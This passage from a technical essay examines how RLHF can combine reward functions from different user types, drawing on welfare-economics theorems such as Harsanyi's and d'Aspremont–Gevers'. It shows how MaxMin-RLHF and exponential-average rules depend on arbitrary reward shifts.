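The rule is also absurd, because a response's combined score can fall when a user comes to like it more. Suppose type A's reward for y1 rises from 6 to 5 + √2, which is about 6.41. The combined score of y1 falls from 4.5 to 4. Other small changes in reward can change the score by much more. For example, if q is a fraction for which q√2 is very close to 4 − 1,000,000, then the reward 1,000,000 + q√2 is very close to 4, but its value under g is 1,000,000. Every additive function that is not a constant multiple of x takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values on every interval,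 however short.

Any condition that keeps g within bounds on some interval therefore forces g to be a multiple of x. Several mild conditions do this.

If g is monotone on an interval, its values there lie between its values at the two endpoints. If g is continuous at even one point, it stays within 1 of its value at that point on some interval around the point.

It is also enough for g to stay between −M and M on a set of positive measure (positive total length), even if the set contains no interval. Hugo Steinhaus proved that the differences between members of such a set include every number in some interval around zero. Since g is additive, its values on that interval lie between −2M and 2M.

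Measurability is also enough, because every measurable function is bounded on some set of positive measure. A function is measurable if the inputs that give outputs in any chosen range form a set with a well-defined length. The sets where g lies between −1 and 1, between −2 and 2, and so on together cover every real number, so at least one has positive measure, and Steinhaus's result applies.

Shirali and colleagues require only "weak" assumptions in the proposition, and they give monotonicity and continuity as examples in the proof. Monotonicity seems the more natural one for rewards. If someone comes to value a response more and nobody else's reward changes, it would be strange for the response's combined score to fall. Continuity is useful in practice because the rewards are estimates. If the measured probability that A picks y1 over y3 changes from 0.881 to 0.882, the estimated gap changes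 by about 0.01, and a change that small shouldn't transform the model. Measurability has little ethical content, but requiring it excludes no usable rule, since the usual proof that Hamel's functions exist relies on the axiom of choice and nobody can write one as a program.

Unanimity excludes the irregular rules as well as negative weights, so a developer who accepts it doesn't need a separate regularity condition. Unanimity requires g_A(a) + g_B(b) > 0 whenever a and b are both positive. Setting b = 1 gives g_A(a) > −g_B(1) for every positive a. So g_A is bounded below on the positive numbers and cannot be one of Hamel's functions. The same argument applies to g_B.

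### Rewards that take only some values

The proof by Shirali and colleagues also assumes "a sufficiently large space of alternatives", where rewards can take any value in a closed interval. Without an assumption like this, even a smooth rule can determine the policy without being affine.

Suppose the gaps between A's rewards are always whole numbers, as they are in the running example, and take the rule

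f(r_A, r_B) = (r_A + r_B)/2 + 0.1 · sin(2π · r_A).

The sine term doesn't change when r_A changes by a whole number, so it is the same for all three responses. It adds nothing on the original rewards, and adds 0.1 to every score if A's rewards all rise by 0.25. In both cases, the policy is the same as the one the average gives. Stronger regularity conditions don't exclude such rules. With 0.05 in place of 0.1, the rule is smooth and increasing in both rewards, but still not affine.

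A single response with an in-between reward exposes the problem. If A's reward for y3 were 4.25, the combined gap between y1 and y3 would be 0.275 on the original rewards but 0.475 after A's rewards rose by 0.25. If rewards can take any value in an interval, the gaps between them include every small size, and no wave-like term can repeat at all those sizes. Even a short interval is enough, because a large gap can be split into small ones.

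Even if each type's rewards fill an interval, the rule need not be affine. Suppose that B's reward is always 10 minus A's. Both rewards can take any value from 0 to 10, but their sum is 10 for every response. Shifts change the sum by the same amount for every response, so a developer could add the square of r_A + r_B to the combined reward without affecting the policy. To force the rule to be affine, the pairs (r_A, r_B) must fill an area, such as a small square, in which each reward can change while the other stays fixed. With n types, the lists of rewards must fill an n-dimensional region.

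Taken literally, the assumption is false of any language model with a limit on the length of its answers, because such a model has finitely many possible responses and their rewards cannot fill an interval. The assumption is more plausible as a description of what the developer doesn't know in advance. If each type could have any reward function, whatever the others have, then every pair of reward lists is possible and the rule must handle them all. Two responses are then enough, because the derivation never compares more than two lists at a time.

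### Users who share a few features

Even before seeing any data, though, a developer may expect people's rewards to be related. Someone's opinion of an answer might depend mainly on its accuracy, length and friendliness, with different people weighting these features differently. Aouad and colleagues make an assumption of this kind in their analysis of standard RLHF. Park and colleagues use representation learning, which looks for shared features, as one way to handle users' differing rewards. If there are more user types than features, the lists of rewards cannot vary in every direction.

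Suppose a third type, C, always has a reward halfway between A's and B's. Its rewards for y1, y2 and y3 are 4.5, 5 and 4. The quantity

r_A + r_B − 2 · r_C

is then zero for every response, and a shift changes it equally for all of them. As with the opposed types, a developer could add its square, or any other function of it, to the average of the three rewards. Adding 10 to A's rewards would raise every score by 3.33 through the average and by 100 through the square. The gaps between the scores would stay the same, and so would the policy.

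In this example and in the one with whole-number gaps, the non-affine rule gives the same policy as a weighted sum. The same is true of any continuous, policy-invariant pointwise rule, however restricted the rewards are.

To see why, let d be any list of gaps that can occur between two responses, with one gap for each type. Policy-invariance means that f(p + d) − f(p) is the same for every starting list p. Call this combined gap ψ(d). We need weights w such that ψ(d) = w · d for every possible d. Such weights exist if the combined gaps obey every linear relation that the lists of gaps obey. So suppose that

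a_1 · d_1 + … + a_k · d_k = 0

for some real numbers a_1, …, a_k. Choose a large number N. Start from a list of zeros and add d_1 about N · a_1 times, d_2 about N · a_2 times, and so on, rounding each count to a whole number and subtracting where the count is negative. Without the rounding, we would return exactly to zero. With it, we end within a fixed distance of zero, however large N is.

Since f is continuous, it is bounded within that distance, so its total change is bounded. The total change also equals N · (a_1 · ψ(d_1) + … + a_k · ψ(d_k)), up to a bounded rounding error. This can stay bounded as N grows only if the sum in brackets is zero. The combined gaps therefore obey the same relation as the lists of gaps, and suitable weights exist.

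When rewards are restricted, a rule can have a stranger formula, but it can't produce a policy outside the weighted-sum family. The more important effect in practice is that different weights can give the same policy. With types A, B and C, weights of 1/3 each, weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and weights of 0, 0 and 1 all produce scores of 4.5, 5 and 4. So do weights of 1, 1 and −1. The negative weight on C doesn't violate unanimity here, because C's gain is always the average of A's and B's and so can't exceed both of theirs. The previous section's argument against negative weights relies on a case where the type with the negative weight gains far more than the others.

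Suppose a million people's rewards are each a weighted sum of the same ten features. The combined reward is a weighted sum of those rewards, so it is also a weighted sum of the ten features. A developer who chooses a million personal weights is therefore choosing only the ten feature weights in the combined reward, so two developers could give people different weights and still train identical models.

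For a single prompt with few responses, requiring the scores to be a weighted sum of users' rewards may not restrict the policy. In the original example with types A and B, any three scores for y1, y2 and y3 equal some weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant. For instance, weights of −6/7 for A and −5/7 for B give y1 and y2 the same score and y3 a score 1 higher. The requirement does restrict the policy when a developer has to use the same weights on other prompts. On a prompt where both types prefer the same response, those negative weights would rank it below the alternative.

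## The same result in welfare economics

In the 1970s, economists proved a result closely related to the affine one while studying how a government should weigh the welfare of different citizens. They were responding to Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1951 that if a planner knows only how each person ranks the options, no way of combining those rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Amartya Sen asked what becomes possible when the planner can also compare one person's welfare with another's.

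Sen gave each person a utility function, which plays the same role as a reward function, and looked for rules that turn everyone's utilities into one ranking of the options. He described what the planner knows by listing the changes to the utilities that must not affect the ranking. The table below follows *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) and *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006), which reviews the field and Roberts's own results from 1980.

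| What the planner can compare across people | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain under Arrow's other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate increasing transformation for each person | None, unless one person decides everything |
| Levels only | The same increasing transformation for everyone | The utility of one person, such as the worst off |
| Gains and losses only | A separate constant for each person and one positive factor for everyone | Weighted sums |
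| Gains, losses and levels | One constant and one positive factor for everyone | Weighted sums, worst-off rules and some others |

Economists call the third case cardinal unit comparability. Formally, the ranking must stay the same when every person's utility changes from u_i(y) to

a_i + b · u_i(y),

where each person i has their own constant a_i, and the positive factor b is the same for everyone. In the running example, the planner can say that type B gains more from getting y2 instead of y1 than type A loses, because 6 exceeds 5 whatever the constants and the factor are. The planner can't say which type is better off.

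The constants a_i are the shifts from earlier sections. If all types share the same logistic curve, comparisons also fix b at 1, so they provide slightly more information than cardinal unit comparability assumes.

### Gains without levels lead to a weighted sum

If a planner can compare people's gains in utility but not their levels of utility, and the planner's rule meets Arrow's other conditions, the rule must rank options by a weighted sum of utilities. Roberts credits this theorem to d'Aspremont and Gevers. Each of its conditions has a counterpart for rewards.

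| Condition in welfare economics | Counterpart for rewards |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain: the rule handles every possible set of utility functions | The developer picks the rule before knowing what users want |
| Independence: the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two | The rule is pointwise |
| Pareto: if everyone prefers one option, it ranks higher | Unanimity |
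| Non-dictatorship: no one person always gets their way | At least two types have positive weight |
| Cardinal unit comparability | Ranking-invariance |

The match for independence is only approximate. Shirali and colleagues assume a pointwise rule, whereas d'Aspremont and Gevers derive a similar property from independence and a strict form of the Pareto condition. Under this property, the ranking can use people's utilities for an option but no other fact about it. If the ranking is also continuous, it has a numerical score that depends only on those utilities, as Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Welfarist Control Design*, a tutorial for engineers.

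The theorem is about rankings, so it matches the weaker result of the previous section and doesn't exclude the exponential of the average.

D'Aspremont and Gevers also prove that if the rule must treat people equally, the weights must be equal. They adapt an argument by the mathematician John Milnor that is short enough to try on the example.

We can compare y1, with rewards (6, 3), to an imaginary response with the same total, (1, 8). Equal treatment means that swapping A's and B's rewards makes no difference, so we can replace (6, 3) with (3, 6). Subtracting 1 from A's rewards and 6 from B's in both (3, 6) and (1, 8) gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), and these shifts don't change the ranking. The resulting lists differ only by a swap, so they tie, and y1 must tie with the imaginary response. But y2, with rewards (1, 9), is better than the imaginary response for B and equally good for A, so it ranks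 above y1, just as it does when we average the rewards.

This argument never uses the common factor b, so it applies to rewards whose unit is already fixed. It also doesn't require a continuity assumption, because equal treatment and the strict Pareto condition replace it.

The theorem does require knowing how large the gains and losses are, not just how they rank by size. If one person gains more than either of two others loses, the total might rise or fall. Roberts proves that if a planner can use only the ranking of gains and losses between the two options being compared, the only rule left gives equal weight to two people and ignores everybody else. Economists usually work out the sizes from comparisons with other options. Choice probabilities make that unnecessary because they already give the sizes.

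### Can missing information justify the average?

Much of the theorem's conclusion is already in its assumptions, so it is a weaker argument for adding up rewards than it looks. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that a sum of utilities does not depend on how utility is distributed, and that cardinal unit comparability builds this in. Someone who thinks badly off people should come first has no reason to accept that condition as a moral principle.

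We can't infer users' reward levels from comparisons, but this limit of the data doesn't mean that levels are irrelevant. Similarly, a clinic that recorded only changes in its patients' temperatures couldn't tell who had a fever, but it would still matter who did.

Roberts distinguishes two reasons why a planner might lack a comparison. The comparison may be meaningless, in which case no rule should depend on it. Or it may be meaningful, but the planner doesn't have the information. A cautious planner could then rank two options only when every possible value of the missing numbers gives the same ranking, while a bolder one could estimate the numbers.

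Suppose a developer wants to help whichever type is worse off. The comparisons are consistent with A being worse off with every response, and also with B being worse off with every response. A cautious developer would therefore rank one response above another only if both types prefer it. In the running example, A and B disagree about every pair, so the developer can't rank any of the responses.

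Estimation gives a more useful answer. Suppose the developer is sure that one type is far worse off than the other, whatever the model says, and puts probability p on its being A. Up to a constant, the expected reward of the worse-off type is

p · r(y; A) + (1 − p) · r(y; B).

If p is a half, this ranks responses as the average does. So someone who cares about levels but doesn't know which type is worse off can still end up using the average, if they think both types are equally likely to be. At p = 0.6, y1 overtakes y2. The weights now represent a belief about which type is worse off, so the developer should revise them when evidence arrives. Roberts mentions income as a common indicator of well-being. If the types' levels might be close, the formula no longer holds, because which type is worse off could depend on the response.

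Other arguments for a sum allow levels to be compared. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls the assumption that only gains are comparable somewhat arbitrary, and derives a similar result when levels are comparable too. In this setting, economists often require that anyone who is equally well off under two options has no influence on the choice between them. Roberts reports that this leaves only rules that focus on the worst off, the best off or the total. The requirement holds automatically under cardinal unit comparability, but when levels are comparable it is a separate moral claim, which people who care about inequality may reject. They might judge a sacrifice by A for B's benefit differently if everyone else is much richer than both.

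### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, which considers choices under risk, John Harsanyi (1955) had already reached a weighted sum without relying on missing information. According to Mongin (1994), this argument was one of Harsanyi's three main arguments for utilitarianism. Another was about what an impartial observer would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", and the third directly defended comparisons between people.

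The theorem concerns lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. It assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility: there is a function v_i such that person i prefers whichever lottery gives the higher average of v_i. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some function V. The only link between society and its members is Pareto indifference, which requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that

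V(y) = b + w_1 · v_1(y) + … + w_n · v_n(y)

for some fixed numbers b and w_1, …, w_n.

The proof is short. For a lottery p, let V(p) be society's expected utility and v(p) the list of everyone's expected utilities. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same list have the same value for society, so V(p) = F(v(p)) for some function F. Now choose p with probability t and another lottery q with probability 1 − t. Expected utilities average in the same proportions, for society as well as for each person, so

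F( t · v(p) + (1 − t) · v(q) ) = t · F(v(p)) + (1 − t) · F(v(q)).

F therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line between two possible lists, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

For example, suppose that rewards are expected utilities and that a fourth response, y4, has rewards of 3.5 for A and 6 for B. These are halfway between the rewards for y1 and y2, so both types are indifferent between y4 and a coin flip between y1 and y2. Society must then be indifferent too. But a rule that adds the square roots of the rewards, to favour people who have less, gives y4 a score of 4.32 and the coin flip an average score of 4.09.

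If y4 were slightly worse for everyone, with rewards of 3.4 and 5.9, both types would prefer the coin flip, but the square-root rule would still rank y4 higher, with a score of 4.27. Knowing the true levels of everyone's reward wouldn't remove the conflict, because it comes from the curve in the rule.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses giving a powerful AI a single objective on behalf of everyone. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to base such an objective on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post warns that adding a separate term for equality could lead the AI to make a choice that everyone opposes.

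The post replaces Pareto indifference with the more familiar requirement that society prefer whatever everyone prefers, and assumes that everyone prefers some option C to some option D. Pareto indifference then follows. Suppose everyone is indifferent between options A and B. If we mix a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so society does too, however small the chance is. Society therefore can't strictly prefer B to A. Swapping A and B shows that it can't strictly prefer A to B either.

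Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, and even the stronger requirement doesn't make the weights equal. Doubling one person's utility function and halving their weight changes neither their choices nor society's. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) points out that expected-utility preferences determine neither the scale nor the additive constant of each person's utility function, so they provide no common unit. The theorem therefore supports only some weighted sum, not specifically the population average for which Aouad and colleagues cite it. Justifying equal weights requires a principle of equal treatment and a common unit in which to apply it.

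### A policy is a lottery, but the KL penalty is not a utility

For a given prompt, a policy is a lottery over responses. If each user ranks policies by their own expected reward, Harsanyi's theorem applies to the first part of the training objective, the expected combined reward.

Comparisons between single responses can't show whether users rank policies this way. If type A's rewards of 6, 1 and 4 are expected utilities, A must be indifferent between a model that always gives y3 and one that gives y1 60% of the time and y2 40% of the time. But fitting the logistic model estimates rewards from how consistently people choose, not from how they feel about risk. A developer could test whether the two agree by asking annotators to choose between models that randomise.

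Adding a KL penalty breaks Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose y4 has its original rewards of 3.5 and 6, and the reference policy gives all four responses equal probability. A model that always gives y4 has a penalty of β · log 4, or about 1.39β. A model that flips a coin between y1 and y2 has a penalty of β · log 2, or about 0.69β. Both types are indifferent between the two models, but the KL-regularised objective scores the coin flip higher, so it violates Pareto indifference. It also isn't an expected utility, because the penalty is not linear in the probabilities.

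Developers can defend this, since the penalty guards against errors in the learned reward and doesn't represent anyone's welfare. A weaker kind of unanimity also survives. If the weights sum to one, the full objective equals

Σ w_u · ( E[ r(x, y; u) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ),

where the sum is over user types u. This is a weighted average of the objectives a developer would use to train for each type alone. With non-negative weights, a policy that does better on every type's own penalised objective also does better on the combined one.

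### Does expected utility measure welfare?

Sen and, later, John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities only describe choices between lotteries. The theorem doesn't show that these utilities measure how well someone's life goes.

Suppose three outcomes would give a person 0, 1 and 4 units of well-being. The person is cautious, and is indifferent between getting 1 unit for certain and a coin flip between 0 and 4, even though the coin flip gives 2 units on average. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the square roots of the well-being levels, correctly describe these choices. If everyone is like this, adding up utilities means adding up the square roots of well-being, which gives priority to people who have less. Harsanyi's formula would still hold, but following it would no longer mean maximising total well-being.

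*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues instead that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and that their utilities already include that aversion. Critics can reply that a person's caution about their own prospects doesn't determine how much others should give up for them.

Even if the objection is right, a developer who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must still rank policies by a weighted sum of users' utilities, whatever those utilities measure. But the developer can't claim, without a further argument, that the model maximises users' total welfare.

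### Is a fair lottery better than its outcomes?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond rejected the assumption that society should rank lotteries by expected utility. If type A has a weight of 6/11 and type B has 5/11, y1 and y2 both score about 4.64. A coin flip between them has the same expected score, so on Harsanyi's assumptions society is indifferent between flipping the coin and giving A its favourite. Diamond thought the coin flip could be better because it gives B a fair chance.

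One reply is that a preference for the coin flip leads to inconsistent plans. If the coin favours A, society again has to choose between giving A its favourite and flipping a coin, and the same preference seems to lead to another flip. Diamond's defenders can answer that it matters that B has already had a chance. They would then have to include this history in the description of each outcome, which makes it harder to say what the theorem rules out.

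The comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discuss a case in which one agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with staples. If they fight over it, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off in expectation would have to prefer a 50–50 lottery to either certain outcome, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. One commenter suggests using a coin flip to decide which objective to give the AI. Another replies that the agents would then have settled the fair division themselves, and the AI's objective would still not represent that division.

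Hall and colleagues describe a similar choice in automated systems between equal expected outcomes and equal actual outcomes. A language model that answers the same prompt many times can give each type of user its favourite response half the time, so a fair lottery also divides the actual responses fairly.

KL-regularised training produces lotteries over responses, but it doesn't make them fair. When two responses have equal combined rewards, the trained policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. If the reference policy gave y1 nine times as often as y2, the trained policy will too.

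### Deriving a common unit

Both routes to equal weights need a common unit, and economists have often doubted that there is one. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) quote Gareth Myles, who wrote in 2008 that assuming more comparability takes "an increasing degree of pure faith". They instead consider the smallest difference a person can notice, which could provide a unit based on observable choices. The logistic model's unit is broadly similar because it also comes from choices.

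*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, August 2026) derives a common unit of utility from people's preferences. It begins with a case in which everyone's utility rises by exactly t when they receive t more units of some good. A utility difference of t then represents the value of t extra units of that good for every person.

Their general version replaces the good with a family of changes φ_t to the state of the world. Making a change of size t and then one of size s must be the same as making a single change of size t + s. The family is a common unit if

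u_i( φ_t(x) ) = u_i(x) + t

for every person i, every state x and every feasible t. Choosing a unit determines each person's utility function up to an added constant, which is the same ambiguity that comparisons leave in a reward. For utilities that share a unit, the authors prove that cardinal unit comparability, independence, strict Pareto and equal treatment together imply the unweighted sum.

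However, people's preferences may allow several common units, each with its own sum. In the running example, suppose again that rewards are expected utilities, and let the states be policies over y1, y2 and y3. One possible unit is a shift of probability from y3, with 65% going to y1 and 35% to y2. Per unit of probability moved, A gains 0.25 and B gains 1.1. Treating these gains as equal means dividing A's rewards by 0.25 and B's by 1.1, which gives A about 81% of the total weight and puts y1 first. Another unit is a shift with 80% going to y1 and 20% to y2. A then gains 1 and B gains 0.2, so A gets about 17% of the weight and y2 comes first.

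Both units satisfy the definition, and Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between them requires further economic or moral considerations. They don't claim that their utilities measure what anyone feels. A common unit lets a developer add up gains consistently, but the developer still has to explain why that particular change should count equally for A and B.

The theory partly answers Sen and Weymark's objection. When people's expected-utility preferences are varied enough, the only representations that share a unit are suitably scaled expected utilities, their logarithms measured from the worst outcome, and a family of functions in between. This rules out most ways of rescaling a person's utility, so expected utility is a less arbitrary choice than the critics suggested. But the logarithms are also allowed, and adding them amounts to multiplying people's gains.

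Some groups have no common unit. For example, if B's reward is always 10 minus A's, every change that helps one type hurts the other, so no change can raise both utilities by the same amount.

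## Max-min and exponential averages

Putting the worst off first requires comparing people's levels of utility, and choices between pairs of responses contain no information about levels. Some alignment researchers have proposed doing so anyway. The best-known proposal, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), trains a single model to maximize the lowest expected reward among user types.

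### MaxMin-RLHF and its successor

Standard RLHF fits a single reward to everyone's choices, and Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this can serve a minority badly. They measure a user type's loss as how much lower the shared policy scores on that type's KL-regularised objective than the type's own best policy would. Their lower bound on this loss is larger for types with a small share of the population and distinctive preferences.

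Film reviews from IMDb illustrate the problem. The majority cares almost only about positive sentiment, and the minority almost only about brevity. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but did not keep it brief.

MaxMin-RLHF first learns a separate reward model for each type. If the data don't record who belongs to which type, it uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between working out which reward model best explains each annotator's choices and refitting the models. It then looks for the policy that achieves

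max over π of min over u of ( E[ r(x, y; u) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ),

where the expectation is over prompts as well as responses. During training, the algorithm checks which type currently has the lowest average reward and updates the model to raise it.

This check compares one type's reward level with another's, although the comparison data don't determine those levels. The loss in the theorem avoids this problem because it compares two policies using the same type's reward, so the arbitrary constant in that reward cancels.

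Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones on two language models, GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the small film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its results came close to the majority's. They attribute the gap at smaller sizes to the small amount of minority data, which makes the minority's reward model inaccurate.

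Their own method keeps the max-min objective and changes how the rewards are learned. It assumes that all types care about the same few traits but weight them differently, so it can learn the traits from everyone's data. They compared the two methods on a new film-review task and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the film-review task, both groups value brevity, but the minority mostly wants positive sentiment. In the maths task, both groups value correct answers, but the majority prefers short solutions and the minority detailed ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

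| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing traits helps most when the minority is small, but on the maths problems it does worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority reaches 15%. On the film reviews, a max-min policy trained on the true scores reaches 0.808, well above either method's score.

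Inaccurate rewards may not explain the whole shortfall. The true scores share a common scale, so the lowest score has a clear meaning. Reward models trained on comparisons don't recover that scale's zero, so each model's scores can be shifted by an arbitrary constant. On the maths problems, MaxMin-RLHF also does worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, whereas a shortage of data should do more harm when the minority is smaller. The arbitrary constants could cause this difference, but so could ordinary variation between training runs.

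### Scoring each response by its lowest reward

The simplest version of max-min gives each response the lowest reward that any type assigns to it. Here are the results for the running example, with two shifted versions that predict the same choices.

| Version | A's rewards | B's rewards | Lowest reward for y1, y2, y3 | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 1, 4 | 3, 9, 4 | 3, 1, 4 | y3 |
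| B shifted by 5 | 6, 1, 4 | 8, 14, 9 | 6, 1, 4 | y1 |
| A shifted by 10 | 16, 11, 14 | 3, 9, 4 | 3, 9, 4 | y2 |

Any of the three responses can come first. The original version seems to favour a sensible compromise, y3, which both types rank second, but this result depends on constants that nobody measured. In the other two versions, one type has the lower reward for every response, so the rule uses only that type's reward.

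### Maximising the lowest expected reward

MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum after averaging over responses, so it isn't a pointwise rule. The result about affine rules therefore doesn't apply to it directly, and it needs a separate test.

The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest weighted average, if the weights are non-negative and sum to one, because all the weight can go on the lowest number. For a single prompt, the objective is therefore

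max over π of min over w of ( Σ w_u · E[ r(y; u) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ).

The expression in brackets is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so by the minimax theorem we can choose the weights first and the policy second without changing the result. For fixed weights, the best policy is the one for the weighted average reward. It gives the expression a value of β · log Z_w, where Z_w is the normalising sum for that reward. Max-min therefore amounts to finding the weights that minimise β · log Z_w and training on the resulting weighted average.

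If we add a shift c_u to each type's reward, the quantity to minimise becomes

β · log Z_w + Σ w_u · c_u,

where Z_w still uses the original rewards. The shifts have no effect on the policy for given weights, but they change which weights max-min picks. Raising a type's rewards by a constant can only lower its weight or leave it unchanged.

In the original example, max-min makes the two types' expected rewards equal. A's reward is 3 higher than B's for y1, 8 lower for y2 and the same for y3, so y1 must be 8/3 times as likely as y2. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, this happens when A's weight is about 0.63. The table shows how the result changes when we add a constant to A's rewards.

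| Added to A's rewards | Weight on A | Probabilities of y1, y2, y3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.58 or less | 1 | 0.88, 0.01, 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.56, 0.21, 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.47, 0.30, 0.22 |
| 3.13 | 0.50 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 |
| 7.92 or more | 0 | 0.00, 0.99, 0.01 |

In the fourth row, max-min gives the same policy as the plain average. In the first and last rows, it serves one type and ignores the other.

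With any number of types, we can shift their rewards so that the max-min objective selects the best policy for any weights we choose. Let π_w be the policy with the highest weighted average reward after the KL penalty. We shift each type's rewards so that every type has the same expected reward under π_w. The lowest expected reward under π_w then equals the weighted average. Under any other policy, the lowest expected reward is at most the weighted average, so no policy does better than π_w on the max-min objective.

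The full objective also averages over prompts, so fewer constants matter, but some still do. It uses the same weights for every prompt, and those weights depend on each type's average shift across prompts.

A developer could therefore get any policy that max-min produces by choosing weights for the types directly. Max-min sets such weights implicitly, and if the reward levels come from comparisons alone, those weights depend on arbitrary constants.

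Mukherjee and colleagues state a lemma that appears to solve this problem. It picks out the worst-off type as the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy, meaning that the policy spreads its probability most widely over responses. This criterion doesn't use reward levels. Shifting a type's rewards doesn't change its best policy, so it can't change which type the lemma picks out.

However, the lemma is false as stated. In the example, A's best policy has an entropy of about 0.40 and B's about 0.06, so the lemma implies that A is worse off. Adding 10 to A's rewards leaves both entropies unchanged, but B then has the lower reward for every response, and so under every policy. The proof wrongly drops the logarithm of each type's normalising sum, which differs between types and contains the shift. The paper's estimate of how much data its method needs relies on the lemma. Choosing the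 type with the highest entropy would be a well-defined rule, but it would favour people with weak preferences, who aren't necessarily badly off.

### Between the minimum and the average

Park and colleagues propose a family of rules with a parameter α that sets how much priority the worst off receive. If p_A and p_B are the two types' shares of the population, the combined reward is

R_α(y) = (1/α) · log( p_A · exp(α · r(y; A)) + p_B · exp(α · r(y; B)) ),

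or the ordinary average when α = 0. Here are the scores for the original example.

| α | Scores of y1, y2, y3 |
|---|---|
| −∞ (the minimum) | 3, 1, 4 |
| −1 | 3.64, 1.69, 4 |
| 0 (the average) | 4.5, 5, 4 |
| 1 | 5.36, 8.31, 4 |
| ∞ (the maximum) | 6, 9, 4 |

When α is very negative, the lowest reward contributes by far the largest term to the sum. With N equally common types, the score is never more than log(N)/|α| above the minimum, so it approaches the minimum as α falls. By the same argument, it approaches the maximum as α rises. When α is close to zero, the score is roughly the average plus α/2 times the variance of the types' rewards. A slightly negative α therefore subtracts a small penalty for inequality.

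Park and colleagues derive the family from six axioms. Two of them, symmetry and monotonicity, also hold for the plain average. Continuity excludes sudden jumps. Independence of unconcerned agents means people who value two responses equally don't affect which ranks higher. The Pigou-Dalton principle favours moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one. Translation independence means adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the ranking.

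These axioms lead to exponentials by a short route. With at least three people, continuity and independence of unconcerned agents imply that the ranking follows a sum g(r_1) + … + g(r_N), and symmetry makes g the same for everyone. If adding t to every reward must preserve the ranking, then g has to satisfy

g(r + t) = a(t) · g(r) + b(t), with a(t) > 0.

Comparing models by their average score led to the same equation, whose smooth solutions are straight lines and exponentials. The Pigou-Dalton principle excludes positive values of α, which favour inequality. At α = 1, for example, rewards of 0 and 2 score 1.43, while rewards of 1 and 1 score 1.

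This derivation adds the same constant to everyone's reward. The paper's appendix states a stronger version of translation independence, in which the constant can differ from person to person. The exponential rules don't satisfy this version. By Milnor's argument from the previous section, the plain average is the only rule that satisfies it together with symmetry and monotonicity.

### Common and separate shifts

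Adding t to every type's reward multiplies each exponential in the formula by exp(αt). The logarithm turns this factor into αt, and dividing by α leaves t. Every score shifts by t, so the policy stays the same. A common shift also leaves the max-min policy unchanged.

The logarithm is needed for this. Park and colleagues also give a version without it and call the two equivalent because they rank responses the same way. But with a KL penalty, the version without the logarithm has the same problem as the exponential of the average, because adding the same constant to every reward stretches the gaps between scores.

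Separate shifts change more than the overall level. Adding c_A to A's rewards and c_B to B's gives

(1/α) · log( p_A · exp(α · c_A) · exp(α · r(y; A)) + p_B · exp(α · c_B) · exp(α · r(y; B)) ).

This is the original formula with p_A multiplied by exp(α · c_A) and p_B by exp(α · c_B). Rescaling these products to sum to one changes every score by the same amount, so separate shifts have the same effect on the policy as changing the types' population shares.

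At α = −1, adding 5 to B's rewards is equivalent to cutting B's share of the population from 50% to about 0.7%. The scores become 6.57, 1.69 and 4.69, and y1 wins. If we instead add 10 to A's rewards, A's share falls to about 0.005%, the scores are 3.69, 9.57 and 4.69, and y2 wins. A developer who uses this rule to protect a minority might in effect remove that minority from the population.

The same problem arises for every α other than zero, although the shifts must be larger to produce the same change when α is close to zero. At α = 0, both factors equal one, so the population shares do not change.

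### What would fix a common zero?

These rules would be well-defined if developers knew how far apart the levels of the types' rewards are. They would not need the levels themselves, because shifting every type's rewards by the same amount is harmless. In the example, knowing that A and B are equally satisfied with y3 would be enough to fix the gap between their levels, and max-min would then give the result for the original rewards.

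Rough evidence can be enough if one type is clearly worse off. A receives all the weight for every shift in the first row of the policy-level table, so a developer who was sure the true shift lay in that range wouldn't need its exact value. Closer cases require more precision, because adding one unit to A's rewards lowers the probability of y1 from 0.56 to 0.47.

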